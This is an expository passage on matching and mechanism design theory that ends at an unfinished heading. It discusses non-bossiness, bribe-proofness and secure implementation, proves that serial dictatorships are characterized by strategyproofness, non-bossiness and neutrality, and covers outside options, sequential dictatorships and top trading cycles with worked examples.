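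Thomson also asks why a designer should worry only about bribes where the bribed agent gives up nothing, since even under a serial dictatorship one agent can pay another to pass over a room. Suppose agent 1 picks first and values room $a$ at \$100 and room $b$ at \$90, while agent 2 values them at \$100 and \$20. Agent 2 could pay agent 1 \$30 to take $b$. Agent 1 would then get \$120 in value instead of \$100, and agent 2 would get \$70 instead of \$20.

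Schummer (2000), in *Manipulation through Bribes*, defined bribe-proofness, the property that excludes such deals. Let $v_i(x)$ be the amount of money that object $x$ is worth to agent $i$, and let agents report these values. Leaving aside any payments made by the mechanism itself, a mechanism is bribe-proof if there are never two agents $i$ and $j$, a misreport $v'_i$ and a bribe $b$ such that

$$v_i(f_i(v'_i, v_{-i})) + b > v_i(f_i(v)) \quad \text{and} \quad v_j(f_j(v'_i, v_{-i})) - b > v_j(f_j(v)).$$

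The definition also covers the case $i = j$ with $b = 0$, so bribe-proofness includes strategyproofness. Bribe-proofness further implies that no agent can change another's welfare while keeping her own object, which is non-bossiness when preferences are strict. If she could, the agent who stood to gain could pay her a small sum to do it.

But bribe-proofness is extremely demanding. Schummer proved that if there are finitely many outcomes and valuations can vary continuously, no agent's report can affect another agent's payoff in a bribe-proof mechanism, because an agent who is nearly indifferent between two options will switch for a tiny bribe. If there are as many rooms as students, only mechanisms that ignore the reports are bribe-proof. Each student would need a menu that no one else could affect, and no two menus could share a room, because both students might want it. The result holds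 even if transaction costs let only a fraction of each bribe reach the recipient.

The stronger property therefore cannot be achieved in the basic model, so partial protection is more valuable than Thomson's argument implies. Non-bossiness prevents bribes in which the bribed agent keeps her own object, and these require the least trust. Schummer assumes complete trust and describes his results as a worst case.

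Schummer's result requires valuations that can vary continuously, so it does not apply when each agent has only two possible valuations. *Bribeproof mechanisms for two-values domains* (2015) studies this case when each agent either receives a unit or doesn't. It shows that, under a particular payment scheme, a mechanism is bribe-proof exactly when its allocation rule is monotonic and non-bossy.

### Influence over others

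The everyday meaning of "bossy" would apply if agents also cared about what others received or about controlling the process, but Thomson knew of no study of non-bossiness that assumed such preferences. The smallest departure from purely self-regarding preferences he considered was an agent who puts her own assignment first and considers others' assignments only to break ties.

Paes Leme, Schneider and Zhang (2023), in *Nonbossy Mechanisms*, study almost exactly this case, using the example of a broker who represents two buyers in an auction and must get the best possible result for each. If two bids for the first buyer give her the same result, the broker can choose the one that helps the second buyer. They call such motives hidden secondary goals and show that a mechanism is immune to manipulation by agents who have them if and only if it is strategyproof and non-bossy.

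The same reasoning applies to rooms. Under a strategyproof mechanism, an agent cannot get a better room by lying, and she won't accept a worse one for the sake of a secondary goal, so the only lies left are those that get her the same room. Such a lie can change someone else's room if the mechanism is bossy, but not if it is non-bossy. An agent who prefers the allocation that results from the lie will tell it, even if nobody pays her to. She might be the other person's friend or enemy.

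This gives non-bossiness a strategic meaning that doesn't depend on pairs coordinating. But the designer has to guard against every possible secondary goal. If agents' secondary goals concerned only others' welfare, it would be enough that no one could change another's welfare without changing her own assignment. Thomson recommends this weaker version for the collusion argument too, since no one pays for a change that leaves her equally well off. The two versions differ when preferences have ties, as in Klaus's markets with identical houses.

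### Solidarity and consistency

When one agent's tastes change through no fault or merit of the others, a principle of solidarity requires that either none of the others end up worse off or none end up better off. Economists call this principle welfare dominance under preference replacement.

For efficient mechanisms with strict preferences, the principle implies non-bossiness. Suppose an agent changes her report but keeps her room, so the others still share the same set of rooms. By the principle, the others either all weakly gain or all weakly lose. If any of them strictly gained, the original allocation would have been inefficient. If any strictly lost, the new allocation would be inefficient. So no one's welfare changes, and because preferences are strict, everyone keeps the same room.

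Thomson objects that non-bossiness keeps only a small part of the principle, because it applies only when one agent's preferences change and her assignment stays the same. Serial dictatorships are non-bossy, yet a change in one agent's preferences can hurt a second agent and help a third. Suppose agents pick in the order $1, 2, 3$, agent 2 ranks $b, c, a$ and agent 3 ranks $a, c, b$. If agent 1 takes $a$, agent 2 gets $b$ and agent 3 gets $c$. If agent 1's favourite becomes $b$ instead, agent 2 falls to $c$ and agent 3 rises to $a$.

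A mechanism is consistent if, when an agent leaves with her room and the mechanism runs again for the remaining agents and rooms, everyone still gets the same room as before. Consistency implies non-bossiness, even without assuming efficiency. If two reports by an agent win her the same room, then removing her and that room leaves the same problem in both cases. The mechanism gives that problem one solution, so by consistency the others must have had the same rooms under both reports.

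Non-bossiness does not imply consistency. A housing office could let three students pick in order of seniority but let any two students pick in reverse order. For each fixed group, this is a serial dictatorship and therefore non-bossy. But if the most senior of the three leaves with her room, the other two pick in the opposite order and may end up with each other's rooms. Non-bossiness does not rule this out because it never compares groups of different sizes. Thomson therefore thinks someone who finds consistency appealing should require it directly.

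### Fairness, continuity and simplicity

A non-bossy rule can still be unfair. Requiring non-bossiness excludes the rule of Satterthwaite and Sonnenschein, which gives everything to one person, but a dictatorship can do the same and still be non-bossy. Non-bossiness restricts how the allocation responds to a report, not how well anyone fares. Thomson suggests that someone who cares about fair shares should require them directly, for example by ruling out envy or by guaranteeing each agent at least the value of an equal share.

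The rule's discontinuity doesn't justify the axiom either, since Thomson shows that continuity and non-bossiness are independent. If agent 1 always gets nothing but the split between agents 2 and 3 varies smoothly with her tastes, the rule is continuous and bossy. Selling an object to whoever reports the highest value for it, at that price, is non-bossy but discontinuous, because a tiny change in one report can determine who gets the object.

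Satterthwaite and Sonnenschein defended non-bossiness on grounds of simplicity. In a competitive market, the only features of agents' preferences that matter are their marginal rates of substitution at their current bundles, the rates at which they would be just willing to exchange one good for another. If preferences change but these rates do not, the allocation stays the same. They concluded that a bossy mechanism could not have this simple form.

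Thomson gives a counterexample in which three agents each own five units of each of two goods. At first the goods trade one for one. Agent 2 gives agent 3 two units of good 2 for two units of good 1, and agent 1 keeps what she has. Then agent 1 comes to value good 1 half as much relative to good 2, and its price halves. She still keeps her five units of each, but agent 2 now gets four units of good 1 for her two units of good 2.

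| Agent | Bundle at first (good 1, good 2) | Bundle after agent 1's tastes change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $(5, 5)$ | $(5, 5)$ |
| 2 | $(7, 3)$ | $(9, 3)$ |
| 3 | $(3, 7)$ | $(1, 7)$ |

The market has the simple form but is still bossy. The simplicity argument does not apply to this case because agent 1's marginal rate changes while her bundle stays the same.

The example depends on kinks in the indifference curves of agents 2 and 3, which let them want the same amount of good 2 at both prices. In Thomson's setting, an agent's demand for good 2 depends only on its price. If the curves were smooth, agents 2 and 3 would both want less of good 2 when its relative price rose, so agent 1 would have to get more of it. Thomson leaves open whether smoothness would be enough to rule out such an example with more than two goods.

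Non-bossiness doesn't guarantee simplicity either. One rule selects the efficient allocation at which every agent is indifferent between her bundle and the same multiple of a fixed reference bundle. Finding that multiple requires whole indifference curves, not just marginal rates at a point, yet the rule is non-bossy. If an agent changed her report but kept her bundle and the multiple rose, everyone else would be better off with the same resources, so the original allocation would have been inefficient. If the multiple fell, the new allocation would be inefficient. House allocation has no marginal rates, so the simplicity argument doesn't apply there.

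### The argument from scarcity

The market example also illustrates Thomson's main argument against non-bossiness. Allocation rules should respond to how scarce each good is, and scarcity depends on everyone's preferences. When agent 1 loses interest in good 1, the good becomes less scarce, and it seems reasonable that agent 2, who is buying it, should benefit. Non-bossiness forbids this only because agent 1 keeps the same bundle.

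Thomson lists several well-regarded strategyproof rules that non-bossiness would exclude, including the Vickrey auction and deferred acceptance. In housing markets where agents may be indifferent between houses, some rules are efficient and strategyproof and never leave anyone worse off than if she had kept her own house, but all of these rules are bossy.

The argument is less persuasive when there are no prices or priorities. If a student changes her ranking and keeps her room, the same people with the same tastes share the same remaining rooms. The only new information is how she ranks rooms she doesn't get. *Rawlsian Assignments* (2022) gives a reason to ignore this information, in a model where agents receive probabilities of getting each object. The result applies to rules that maximize the expected utility of the worst-off agent, then of the next worst-off, and so on. If an agent's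 new report doesn't change her own probabilities, the same probabilities remain to be divided among the same people, so the others' expected utilities must stay the same.

The disagreement is about whether someone's interest in an object she doesn't receive should affect who gets it. In a market it does, through the price. In school choice, a student's priority can have a similar effect if it gives her a claim to a place she ends up not taking. When rooms are assigned without prices or priorities, it is harder to say why one student's interest in a room she doesn't get should affect which rooms the others get.

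### Unwanted equilibria

Strategyproofness makes truth-telling an optimal strategy, but other strategies may be equally good. In the four-agent example, agent 2 always picks second, so she never has to settle for the object she ranks third or fourth. She therefore does equally well if she swaps those two objects in her report. If she does so while everyone else is honest, $c$ goes to agent 4 instead of agent 3. No one can gain by changing her own report, so this is a Nash equilibrium with an allocation that the designer didn't intend.

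Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007), in *Secure implementation*, were concerned about such equilibria partly because subjects in experiments with some strategyproof mechanisms rarely reported their true valuations. They call a rule securely implementable if some mechanism gives every agent an optimal strategy that leads to the intended outcome and has no Nash equilibrium with a different one. They proved that this is possible if and only if the rule is strategyproof, non-bossy and has a third property, the outcome-rectangular property:

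$$\text{if } f(R_i, R'_{-i}) = f(R') \text{ for every agent } i, \text{ then } f(R) = f(R').$$

If no single agent can change the allocation by switching from $R'_i$ to $R_i$, then the allocation must not change when all agents switch together.

The third property is necessary because non-bossiness doesn't prevent every unwanted equilibrium. Suppose two people each own a house and prefer the other's, and the mechanism swaps the houses only if both ask. If both claim to prefer their own houses, neither can bring about the swap alone, so these lies are an equilibrium. The mechanism is therefore not securely implementable, even though it is strategyproof and non-bossy. Serial dictatorships over strict preferences are securely implementable because in every equilibrium the first agent gets her favourite object, the second gets her favourite of the rest, and so on.

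Secure implementation therefore gives non-bossiness a clear purpose, but it severely limits the choice of rules. Schummer and Velez (2019) note in *Sequential Preference Revelation in Incomplete Information Settings* that certain dictatorial rules are typically the only strategyproof and non-bossy rules that are securely implementable.

A less demanding goal is to rule out the lies that bossiness can encourage when people report one after another. In Wake County, North Carolina, parents choosing schools can see summaries of the preferences already submitted, and some Estonian municipalities publish families' kindergarten preferences online. In the four-agent example, suppose agents 3 and 4 report first, then agent 1, then agent 2. Agent 2 might plan to match agent 1's ranking only if agent 3 has ranked $a$ last. Agent 3's true ranking is $c, d, a, b$. She would get $d$ by reporting it and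 $c$ by reporting $c, d, b, a$ instead. Agent 2 gets $b$ in both cases, so she has no reason to abandon her plan.

Under a non-bossy mechanism, agent 2 couldn't reward or punish agent 3 without changing her own object. Schummer and Velez show that if agents know each other's preferences, every equilibrium of the sequential game under a strategyproof and non-bossy rule gives all agents the same welfare as truth-telling. This result can fail when preferences are private information.

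In their first example, four agents divide four units of a good, and each has an ideal amount. When the reported ideals add up to more than four, the rule gives everyone the same amount, except that anyone who reports a smaller ideal gets that ideal. Suppose the true ideals are 3, 1, 0 and 0, so that honest reports would give everyone her ideal. If agent 1 reports 3, agent 2 wrongly infers that agents 3 and 4 each want 2. She then expects to get one unit whether she reports 1 or 2, and she reports 2. But agents 3 and 4 report 0, so agents 1 and 2 get two units each, which is worse for both than the honest outcome. Agent 1 foresees this, so she reports 2.5 and gets that amount.

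Agent 2 makes this mistake because the agents' preferences are correlated in an extreme way. For agents who report in a fixed order, Schummer and Velez rule out such cases by assuming that knowing some agents' preferences never excludes any of another agent's possible preferences. Equilibrium welfare then always equals welfare under truthful reporting, so non-bossiness is useful for sequential reporting under fairly ordinary conditions.

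Non-bossiness is useful even for mechanisms that aren't strategyproof. Thomson doubts this, because someone willing to lie for another's benefit would first look for a lie that benefits herself. But in equilibrium she has already chosen her best strategy, so no other lie would benefit her more. *Equilibria of Round-Robin* (2026) gives an example in which three agents take turns picking goods. One agent's first pick decides which of two equilibria they reach. She is indifferent between them, but another agent would have reason to pay her to choose the one he prefers.

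### Theorems with and without the axiom

Thomson accepts two arguments for non-bossiness. The first is that many properties imply it, so a bossy mechanism lacks several other properties too. The four-agent mechanism, for example, is efficient and bossy, so it cannot be pairwise strategyproof or satisfy welfare dominance, and no extension of it to smaller groups is consistent.

His second argument is that non-bossiness makes difficult classes of mechanisms manageable. Strategyproof mechanisms are already very complicated when two agents divide several goods and all the goods must be handed out, and Babaioff and Manaker Morag considered an extension to more agents out of reach without further assumptions. Also requiring neutrality and non-bossiness leaves only mechanisms in which agents pick bundles of fixed maximum sizes in a fixed order.

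But a smaller class of rules is easier to describe partly because it leaves out more. Pápai (1996) showed in a doctoral thesis that strategyproof, non-bossy and efficient rules for allocating bundles must let agents choose one after another, and concluded that only bossy rules can avoid this kind of dictatorship. Requiring non-bossiness also doesn't always leave a single mechanism. *The Domain of RSD Characterization by Efficiency, Symmetry, and Strategy-Proofness* (2026) shows that adding it to a list of axioms for lotteries doesn't single out serial dictatorship with a random order.

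Thomson hoped that non-bossiness would be a temporary assumption that researchers could drop as they learned more. A 2025 theorem by Pycia and Ünver, which Paes Leme and colleagues cite, makes some progress toward this. It shows that nearly all strategyproof mechanisms that choose the best allocation according to a social ranking are sequential dictatorships. The theorem doesn't assume non-bossiness, which follows from its other conditions.

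In 2014, Thomson wrote that the literature lacked a theorem identifying the preference domains on which strategyproofness and non-bossiness together imply group strategyproofness. According to *Incentives and Efficiency in Constrained Allocation Mechanisms*, Samson Alva proved in 2017 that the combination is equivalent to group strategyproofness on a broad class of domains.

Some impossibility results in fair division assume non-bossiness and others don't. *Who Picks First?* (2026) shows that if at least two agents receive more than one good, no strategyproof, neutral and non-bossy mechanism that hands out every good can always ensure that an agent's envy of another would disappear if one good were removed from the other's bundle. A separate result for two agents needs neither non-bossiness nor full strategyproofness. Dropping non-bossiness matters little in that case, because when two agents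 share all the goods, neither can change the other's bundle without changing their own. *Who Picks First?* also cites impossibility results by Coreno and Balbuzanov that don't assume non-bossiness, but these require the mechanism to respect a priority order or satisfy an efficiency condition instead.

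## Which mechanisms satisfy all three axioms when each agent receives one object?

Svensson proved that when preferences are strict and every agent must receive exactly one object, a mechanism is strategyproof, non-bossy and neutral if and only if it is a serial dictatorship. With three agents and three objects, only six of the $6^{216}$ possible mechanisms satisfy all three axioms, one for each order in which the agents can pick.

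Serial dictatorships satisfy all three axioms, as shown above. Proving that no other mechanism does is harder. As Feng and Coreno describe Svensson's approach, neutrality fixes the order of the agents at profiles where all agents have the same preferences, and group strategyproofness extends that order to all other profiles. The proof below follows this plan and uses Maskin monotonicity, which strategyproofness and non-bossiness together imply. Maskin monotonicity means that if preferences change but each agent still ranks their assigned object above everything they ranked it above before, the allocation stays the same.

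### The proof

Let $f$ be a strategyproof, non-bossy and neutral mechanism, and suppose that all agents submit the same ranking, which we call a unanimous profile. The agents receive different objects, so we can number them by how the common ranking orders those objects, with agent 1 receiving the best. Renaming the objects turns any unanimous profile into any other, so by neutrality each agent receives an object of the same rank at every unanimous profile. The numbering is therefore the same for every common ranking.

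If there are as many objects as agents, agent $k$ must get the $k$-th object in the common ranking. If there are spare objects, the mechanism might skip some, for example by leaving everyone's first choice unassigned. In that case, the common ranking has an unassigned object $y$ immediately above an object $x$ that some agent $i$ receives. If we swap the names of $x$ and $y$ in every report, everyone ranks $x$ immediately above $y$, and by neutrality agent $i$ must receive $y$.

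But monotonicity implies that she still receives $x$, because $x$ has only moved up in her ranking. Every other agent holds an object other than $x$ and $y$, and swapping these two neighbours in the ranking doesn't change which objects lie below that agent's object. So the allocation must stay the same, which contradicts neutrality. The mechanism therefore never skips an object, and agent $k$ gets the $k$-th object at every unanimous profile.

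Now take any profile $R$. Let $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ be the allocation that the serial dictatorship with order $1, \dots, n$ selects at $R$. Consider the unanimous profile at which everyone ranks $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n$ in that order, followed by any spare objects. At this profile, $f$ gives $x_k$ to agent $k$. The set containing $x_k$ and everything below it in the common ranking is

$$O \setminus \{x_1, \dots, x_{k-1}\}.$$

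This is the set from which agent $k$ would choose in the serial dictatorship at $R$, and she would choose $x_k$, so she ranks $x_k$ above every other object in the set under $R_k$. If the agents switch from the common ranking to their reports in $R$, each agent therefore still ranks her object above everything she ranked it above before. By monotonicity, $f(R) = x$. Since $R$ could be any profile, $f$ is the serial dictatorship with order $1, \dots, n$.

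Feng and Coreno use this last argument in a short proof of a closely related theorem. *Who Picks First?* also derives a picking order from a unanimous profile, for drafts in which agents can pick several times.

### An example with three agents

Suppose a housing office assigns four rooms to three students using a secret mechanism that satisfies the three axioms. Last year all three students ranked the rooms $a, b, c, d$, and they received $a$, $b$ and $c$ respectively. This year they submit the reports in the third column of the table. Which rooms will they get?

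| Agent | Common ranking used in the proof | Report this year | Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $b, c, d, a$ | $b, a, c, d$ | $b$ |
| 2 | $b, c, d, a$ | $b, c, a, d$ | $c$ |
| 3 | $b, c, d, a$ | $c, b, d, a$ | $d$ |

Last year's result suggests the order $1, 2, 3$. A serial dictatorship with that order would give agent 1 room $b$, agent 2 room $c$ and agent 3 room $d$. To show that the secret mechanism must do the same, we start from the profile where everyone ranks $b, c, d, a$. This is last year's profile with the rooms renamed, so by neutrality agents 1, 2 and 3 get $b$, $c$ and $d$ respectively.

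The agents then switch to their actual reports one at a time. Agent 1 keeps $b$ at the top, so she still gets $b$ by strategyproofness, and the other two agents keep their rooms by non-bossiness. Agent 2 received $c$ although she ranked $b$ higher, so $b$ is not on her menu. Her new report still puts only $b$ above $c$, so she still gets $c$, and the others again keep their rooms. Agent 3 received $d$ although she ranked $b$ and $c$ higher, so neither is on her menu, and she still gets $d$ when she ranks $c$ above $b$.

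The same method predicts the allocation at each of the $24^3 = 13{,}824$ possible profiles from the result at just one of them.

### Where efficiency comes from

Serial dictatorships are Pareto efficient, so the three axioms together imply efficiency, although the theorem doesn't assume efficiency or even non-wastefulness.

We can also show directly that these mechanisms are efficient. Suppose a neutral mechanism selects $x$ at some profile, and let $y$ be any other allocation. If we rename each $x_i$ as $y_i$, the mechanism selects $y$ at the renamed profile. A neutral mechanism is therefore onto, meaning that it selects every allocation at some profile. If it is also strategyproof and non-bossy, then it is group strategyproof, and Feng and Coreno note that every group strategyproof and onto mechanism is efficient.

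Renaming the objects can produce every allocation only because every agent must receive an object. If agents can be left with nothing, a mechanism that never assigns any object is still strategyproof, non-bossy and neutral. *Outside options in neutral allocation of discrete resources* uses this example to show that non-wastefulness must then be assumed separately.

An efficient allocation can still leave agents at the end of the order badly off. If ten agents rank the objects identically, the last one gets her tenth choice. The $k$-th agent always gets one of her $k$ favourite objects, because only $k-1$ objects are gone when she picks. So no agent does worse than she would if everyone else shared her ranking, a guarantee Feng and Coreno call the identical-preference lower bound.

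### Why the theorem needs all three axioms

The three efficient mechanisms from the first section each fail a different axiom and satisfy the other two, so none of the axioms is redundant. The proof also fails at a different point for each mechanism.

Immediate acceptance with the priority order $1, 2, 3$ is neutral and non-bossy but not strategyproof. When all three agents rank $a, b, c$, agent 1 gets $a$, agent 2 gets $b$ and agent 3 gets $c$, as in a serial dictatorship. If agent 3 instead ranks $b$ first, she gets it because she applies for it a round before agent 2 does, whereas the serial dictatorship would still give her $c$. A strategyproof mechanism that gave her $c$ when she ranked $a, b, c$ would not let her get $b$ with any other report.

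The four-agent mechanism in which agent 3 picks before agent 4 only if agents 1 and 2 submit the same ranking is strategyproof and neutral, but it violates non-bossiness. At every unanimous profile, the agents pick in the order $1, 2, 3, 4$. If everyone ranks $a, b, c, d$ and agent 1 then switches to $a, b, d, c$, she still gets $a$, as strategyproofness requires. But agent 4 now picks before agent 3, so those two agents swap objects.

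The mechanism whose order depends on whether agent 1 takes object $a$ is strategyproof and non-bossy, so it is Maskin monotonic. It fails in the first step because, when all agents have the same ranking, agent 2 does better than agent 3 only if that ranking puts $a$ first.

The proof applies neutrality only to profiles at which everyone agrees, so a weaker axiom that covers only those profiles would be enough. Feng and Coreno report that Sen and Singh (2026) used this weaker axiom and identified the sets of possible rankings for which serial dictatorships remain the only solution. Sen and Singh assume non-wastefulness when objects outnumber agents, but the name-swapping argument above makes that assumption unnecessary if agents can submit any strict ranking.

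A still weaker condition requires only that the same agent does best at every unanimous profile, the same agent second best, and so on, without fixing the rank of the object each one gets. Non-wastefulness then becomes essential. A housing office with three students and four rooms could run a serial dictatorship over rooms $a$, $b$ and $c$ and always keep $d$ empty. That mechanism is strategyproof and non-bossy and always favours the students in the same order, but it wastes $d$ even when every student ranks it first.

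Haluk Ergin characterized serial dictatorships in 2000 without any incentive axiom, in a model where the number of agents can vary. According to Feng and Coreno, he used a weak form of efficiency and pairwise versions of consistency and neutrality. Consistency includes a form of non-bossiness, so his theorem still relies on that idea.

### Choosing the order

Svensson's theorem requires a fixed order but does not specify which one. Hamdan (2026), in *Making Serial Dictatorships Fair*, studies how to choose it when each object has its own priority order over the agents, as schools usually do. An agent's envy is justified if she prefers another agent's object and has higher priority for it than that agent does. Serial dictatorships can produce justified envy, so Hamdan looks for the order that produces the fewest cases on average.

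The answer is simplest when all agents share the same ranking, every ranking is equally likely and each object has room for one agent. Every agent then envies everyone who picked before her, and each picker's object is equally likely to be any of the objects. The expected number of cases of justified envy is therefore

$$\frac{1}{|O|} \sum_{i \text{ picks before } j} \big|\{\text{objects at which } j \text{ has priority over } i\}\big|.$$

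The order that minimizes this sum has the fewest pairwise disagreements with the objects' priority orders. Social choice theorists call it the Kemeny ranking.

Suppose three rooms have the priority orders $1, 2, 3$; $2, 3, 1$; and $2, 1, 3$. The picking order $2, 1, 3$ disagrees with the first room about agents 1 and 2 and with the second room about agents 1 and 3. The expected number of cases is $2/3$, compared with 1 for the order $1, 2, 3$. Hamdan shows that the best order instead minimizes a weighted count of disagreements if agents' preferences differ, some rankings are more likely than others, or objects can take several agents.

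### When agents can refuse every object

So far, every agent has had to take an object, but a student might prefer renting privately to some or all of the rooms on offer. In *Outside options in neutral allocation of discrete resources*, Pycia and Ünver allow for this by adding an outside option, written $\emptyset$, to each agent's ranking. Any number of agents can take $\emptyset$. A mechanism is individually rational if it never gives an agent an object that she ranks below $\emptyset$. Neutrality applies only to the objects, so renaming them leaves $\emptyset$ as it is.

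Under these assumptions, a mechanism is strategyproof, non-bossy, neutral, non-wasteful and individually rational if and only if it is a binary serial dictatorship. Agents still pick one at a time, and each takes her favourite among the remaining objects and $\emptyset$. But the next picker can depend on which earlier agents took an object and which opted out, though not on which objects they took. Formally, the mechanism records a 1 for each earlier agent who took an object and a 0 for each who opted out, and a fixed function selects the next agent from this record.

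For example, suppose agent 1 picks first. If she takes a room, agent 2 picks next and agent 3 last. If she rents privately ($\emptyset$), agent 3 picks before agent 2. Agents 2 and 3 both rank $a, b, c, \emptyset$, in that order. If agent 1 takes $a$, agent 2 gets $b$ and agent 3 gets $c$. If agent 1 rents privately, agent 3 gets $a$ and agent 2 gets $b$.

This closely resembles the mechanism in which the order depends on whether agent 1 takes room $a$. That mechanism isn't neutral, because swapping the names of $a$ and $b$ can change the order. But renaming rooms doesn't change whether agent 1 opts out, so neutrality allows the order to depend on that. The opt-out mechanism is also non-bossy, since agent 1 can change the order only by changing what she receives.

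The number of possible mechanisms grows quickly. If $B_n$ is the number of binary serial dictatorships for $n$ agents and at least as many objects, then

$$B_1 = 1, \qquad B_n = n \cdot B_{n-1}^2,$$

because the designer chooses the first agent, then one mechanism for the others in case she takes an object and another in case she opts out. That gives 12 mechanisms for three agents and 576 for four, compared with 6 and 24 serial dictatorships.

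All of these mechanisms are Pareto efficient, but some do not guarantee that each agent does at least as well as she would if everyone shared her ranking. Suppose four agents pick rooms in the order $1, 2, 3, 4$ if agent 1 takes a room and $1, 3, 4, 2$ if she opts out. When all four rank $a, b, c, d, \emptyset$, agent 2 gets $b$. If agent 1 instead opts out, agents 3 and 4 take $a$ and $b$, so agent 2 gets $c$ and is worse off despite having one fewer competitor.

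Feng and Coreno identify when this can't happen. There must be a ranking of the agents such that at most $k-1$ objects are gone whenever the $k$-th agent picks. She can pick later than $k$-th only if enough earlier agents opted out. The three-agent example meets this condition because at most one room is gone when agent 2 picks.

#### Why the earlier proof no longer works

The last step in the proof of Svensson's theorem starts from a profile in which all agents have the same ranking and the mechanism already selects the desired allocation. With an outside option, such a profile may not exist. Suppose a serial dictatorship with order $1, 2, 3$ gives $a$ to agent 1, nothing to agent 2 and $b$ to agent 3. No common ranking produces this allocation, because agent 2 would take $b$ if it were ranked above $\emptyset$, and agent 3 would refuse it if it were ranked below.

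Pycia and Ünver therefore need a much longer proof by induction. To find who picks after a given history, they construct a profile at which the earlier agents end up with the assignments in that history, and everyone else would accept only the rooms already taken and one spare room. By non-wastefulness, someone gets the spare room, and that agent picks next. Most of the proof shows that the identity of the next picker doesn't depend on which rooms the earlier agents took.

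If everyone ranks $\emptyset$ last, no one opts out while any object remains. Every record then consists entirely of 1s until the objects run out, so the order is fixed again. Non-wastefulness is still needed to rule out the mechanism that gives nobody anything.

An outside option also makes it easier to construct a bossy mechanism. Without one, a neutral mechanism can't base the picking order on agent 1's ranking alone, because renaming the rooms can turn any ranking into any other. But renaming can't change how many rooms she ranks above $\emptyset$. A neutral mechanism could therefore let agent 1 pick first, followed by agent 2 if agent 1 ranks every room above $\emptyset$ and by agent 3 otherwise. If agent 1 changes her report from $a, b, c, \emptyset$ to $a, b, \emptyset, c$, she still gets $a$, but agents 2 and 3 swap places in the order.

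#### Why the outside option must never run out

The result requires enough of the outside option for everyone. Pycia and Ünver illustrate this with agents who each receive either a house or a car. Suppose there are three agents, several houses and one car, and agent 1 controls the houses and agent 2 the car. If agent 1 most wants the car and agent 2 most wants a house, they trade. If both want the same house, agent 1 gets it, and if both want the car, agent 2 keeps it.

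This mechanism is group strategyproof and treats all the houses alike, but it isn't any kind of dictatorship, because no agent is certain to get her first choice. Agent 1 can lose the car to agent 2, and agent 2 can lose a house to agent 1. This works because the car is scarce, so agent 2 has something to trade. If there were a car for everyone, agent 1 could take one without agent 2's consent.

Similar trading mechanisms are possible whenever there are some cars but fewer cars than agents, so neutrality among the houses no longer forces agents to pick one after another. Svensson's model corresponds to having no cars, and Pycia and Ünver's to having enough for everyone.

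By contrast, having several outside options that never run out changes little. If students can rent privately or live with their parents, who picks next can depend on whether an earlier student rented, stayed with her parents or took a room, but still not on which room she took. Up to three different students could therefore follow her.

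## What becomes possible without neutrality?

Neutrality is easy to accept when a housing office fills an empty building, but less so when some students already live there. Suppose agent 1 lives in room $a$, agent 2 lives in room $b$, and each has a right to stay. If both rank $a$ first, agent 1 keeps it and agent 2 stays in $b$. Swapping the names of the two rooms in both reports makes both agents rank $b$ first, and neutrality then requires agent 1 to get $b$. But agent 2 lives in $b$ and wants to stay, so no neutral mechanism can respect both agents' rights.

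When agents own objects, individual rationality means that no one receives an object she ranks below her own. Without neutrality, a mechanism can satisfy this, but strategyproofness and non-bossiness no longer guarantee efficiency. For example, a mechanism that ignores the reports has both properties but can be inefficient. In *Incentive compatible allocation and exchange of discrete resources*, Pycia and Ünver (2017) assumed strict preferences and one object per agent, and found all the mechanisms that are efficient, strategyproof and non-bossy, or equivalently, efficient and group strategyproof. Simpler families within this class were found earlier, each extending the one before.

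### Sequential dictatorships

In a sequential dictatorship, agents pick one at a time, and who picks next can depend on what earlier agents took. A history $\sigma$ records which agents have picked and which object each one took. A function $\kappa$ selects the next picker $\kappa(\sigma)$ from the remaining agents, and she takes her favourite remaining object. For example, agent 1 might pick first, followed by agent 2 if agent 1 takes $a$ and by agent 3 otherwise.

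With $n$ agents and $n$ objects, the designer chooses the first picker and then a separate mechanism for the others for each object she might take. The number of sequential dictatorships is therefore

$$S_1 = 1, \qquad S_n = n \cdot S_{n-1}^{\,n}.$$

This gives 24 for three agents and 1,327,104 for four, compared with 6 and 24 serial dictatorships.

All of them are non-bossy. Suppose an agent changes her report but still gets the same object. Her report plays no role before her turn, so the history up to that point is the same. Since she takes the same object, the history after her turn is also the same, and the later agents pick in the same order from the same objects.

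This argument fails if the next picker depends on a part of the ranking that the choice did not reveal. The mechanism in which agent 1's second choice decides whether agent 2 or agent 3 picks next is bossy because taking $a$ reveals her favourite but not her second choice. Thomson remarks that a rule is obviously bossy if the next agent depends on the preferences of those who have already chosen, but this is true only if the rule uses more of those preferences than their choices reveal.

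Sequential dictatorships also have an advantage in equilibrium. Feng and Coreno cite a 2011 result by Fujinaka and Wakayama that, when there are as many objects as agents, sequential dictatorships are the only efficient mechanisms that are securely implementable. But they cannot protect existing tenants, because the first agent to pick can take anyone's room.

### Top trading cycles

To protect tenants, a mechanism can let them trade. David Gale devised the standard procedure, top trading cycles, which Lloyd Shapley and Herbert Scarf published in 1974. Each agent starts out owning one object, and the procedure runs in rounds:

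1. Each remaining agent points to her favourite remaining object, and each remaining object points to its owner.
2. Because there are finitely many agents, the arrows form at least one cycle. An agent who points to her own object forms a cycle by herself.
3. Everyone in a cycle takes the object she points to and leaves. The others start the next round.

Here is an example with four agents:

| Agent | Owns | Ranking | Receives |
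|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $a$ | $b, a, c, d$ | $b$ |
| 2 | $b$ | $c, b, a, d$ | $c$ |
| 3 | $c$ | $a, c, b, d$ | $a$ |
| 4 | $d$ | $a, b, c, d$ | $d$ |

In round one, agent 1 points to $b$, agent 2 to $c$ and agent 3 to $a$. They form a cycle, so they trade and leave. Agent 4 also points to $a$, but nobody wants her room, so she keeps $d$ in round two. No two agents could both have gained by swapping, because agents 1, 2 and 3 each rank their own room second.

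The mechanism is individually rational because an agent can always point to her own object while she remains. Like a serial dictatorship, it is efficient because an agent could do better only by taking an object from someone who left earlier.

An agent cannot gain by lying. Suppose a lie would let her leave with object $x$ earlier than she would by reporting honestly. In that round, the owner of $x$ wants someone else's object, that person wants another's, and so on until someone wants the liar's object. If she had reported honestly and stayed, all these people would have stayed too, because each is waiting for the next person's object. She could therefore still get $x$ later, so honesty gets her $x$ or something better. She also cannot gain by leaving later than she honestly would, since honesty gives her the best object remaining when she leaves. The mechanism is also non-bossy, because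 if two reports get her the same object, the same trades take place, though perhaps in different rounds.

#### Why there is no alternative for owned objects

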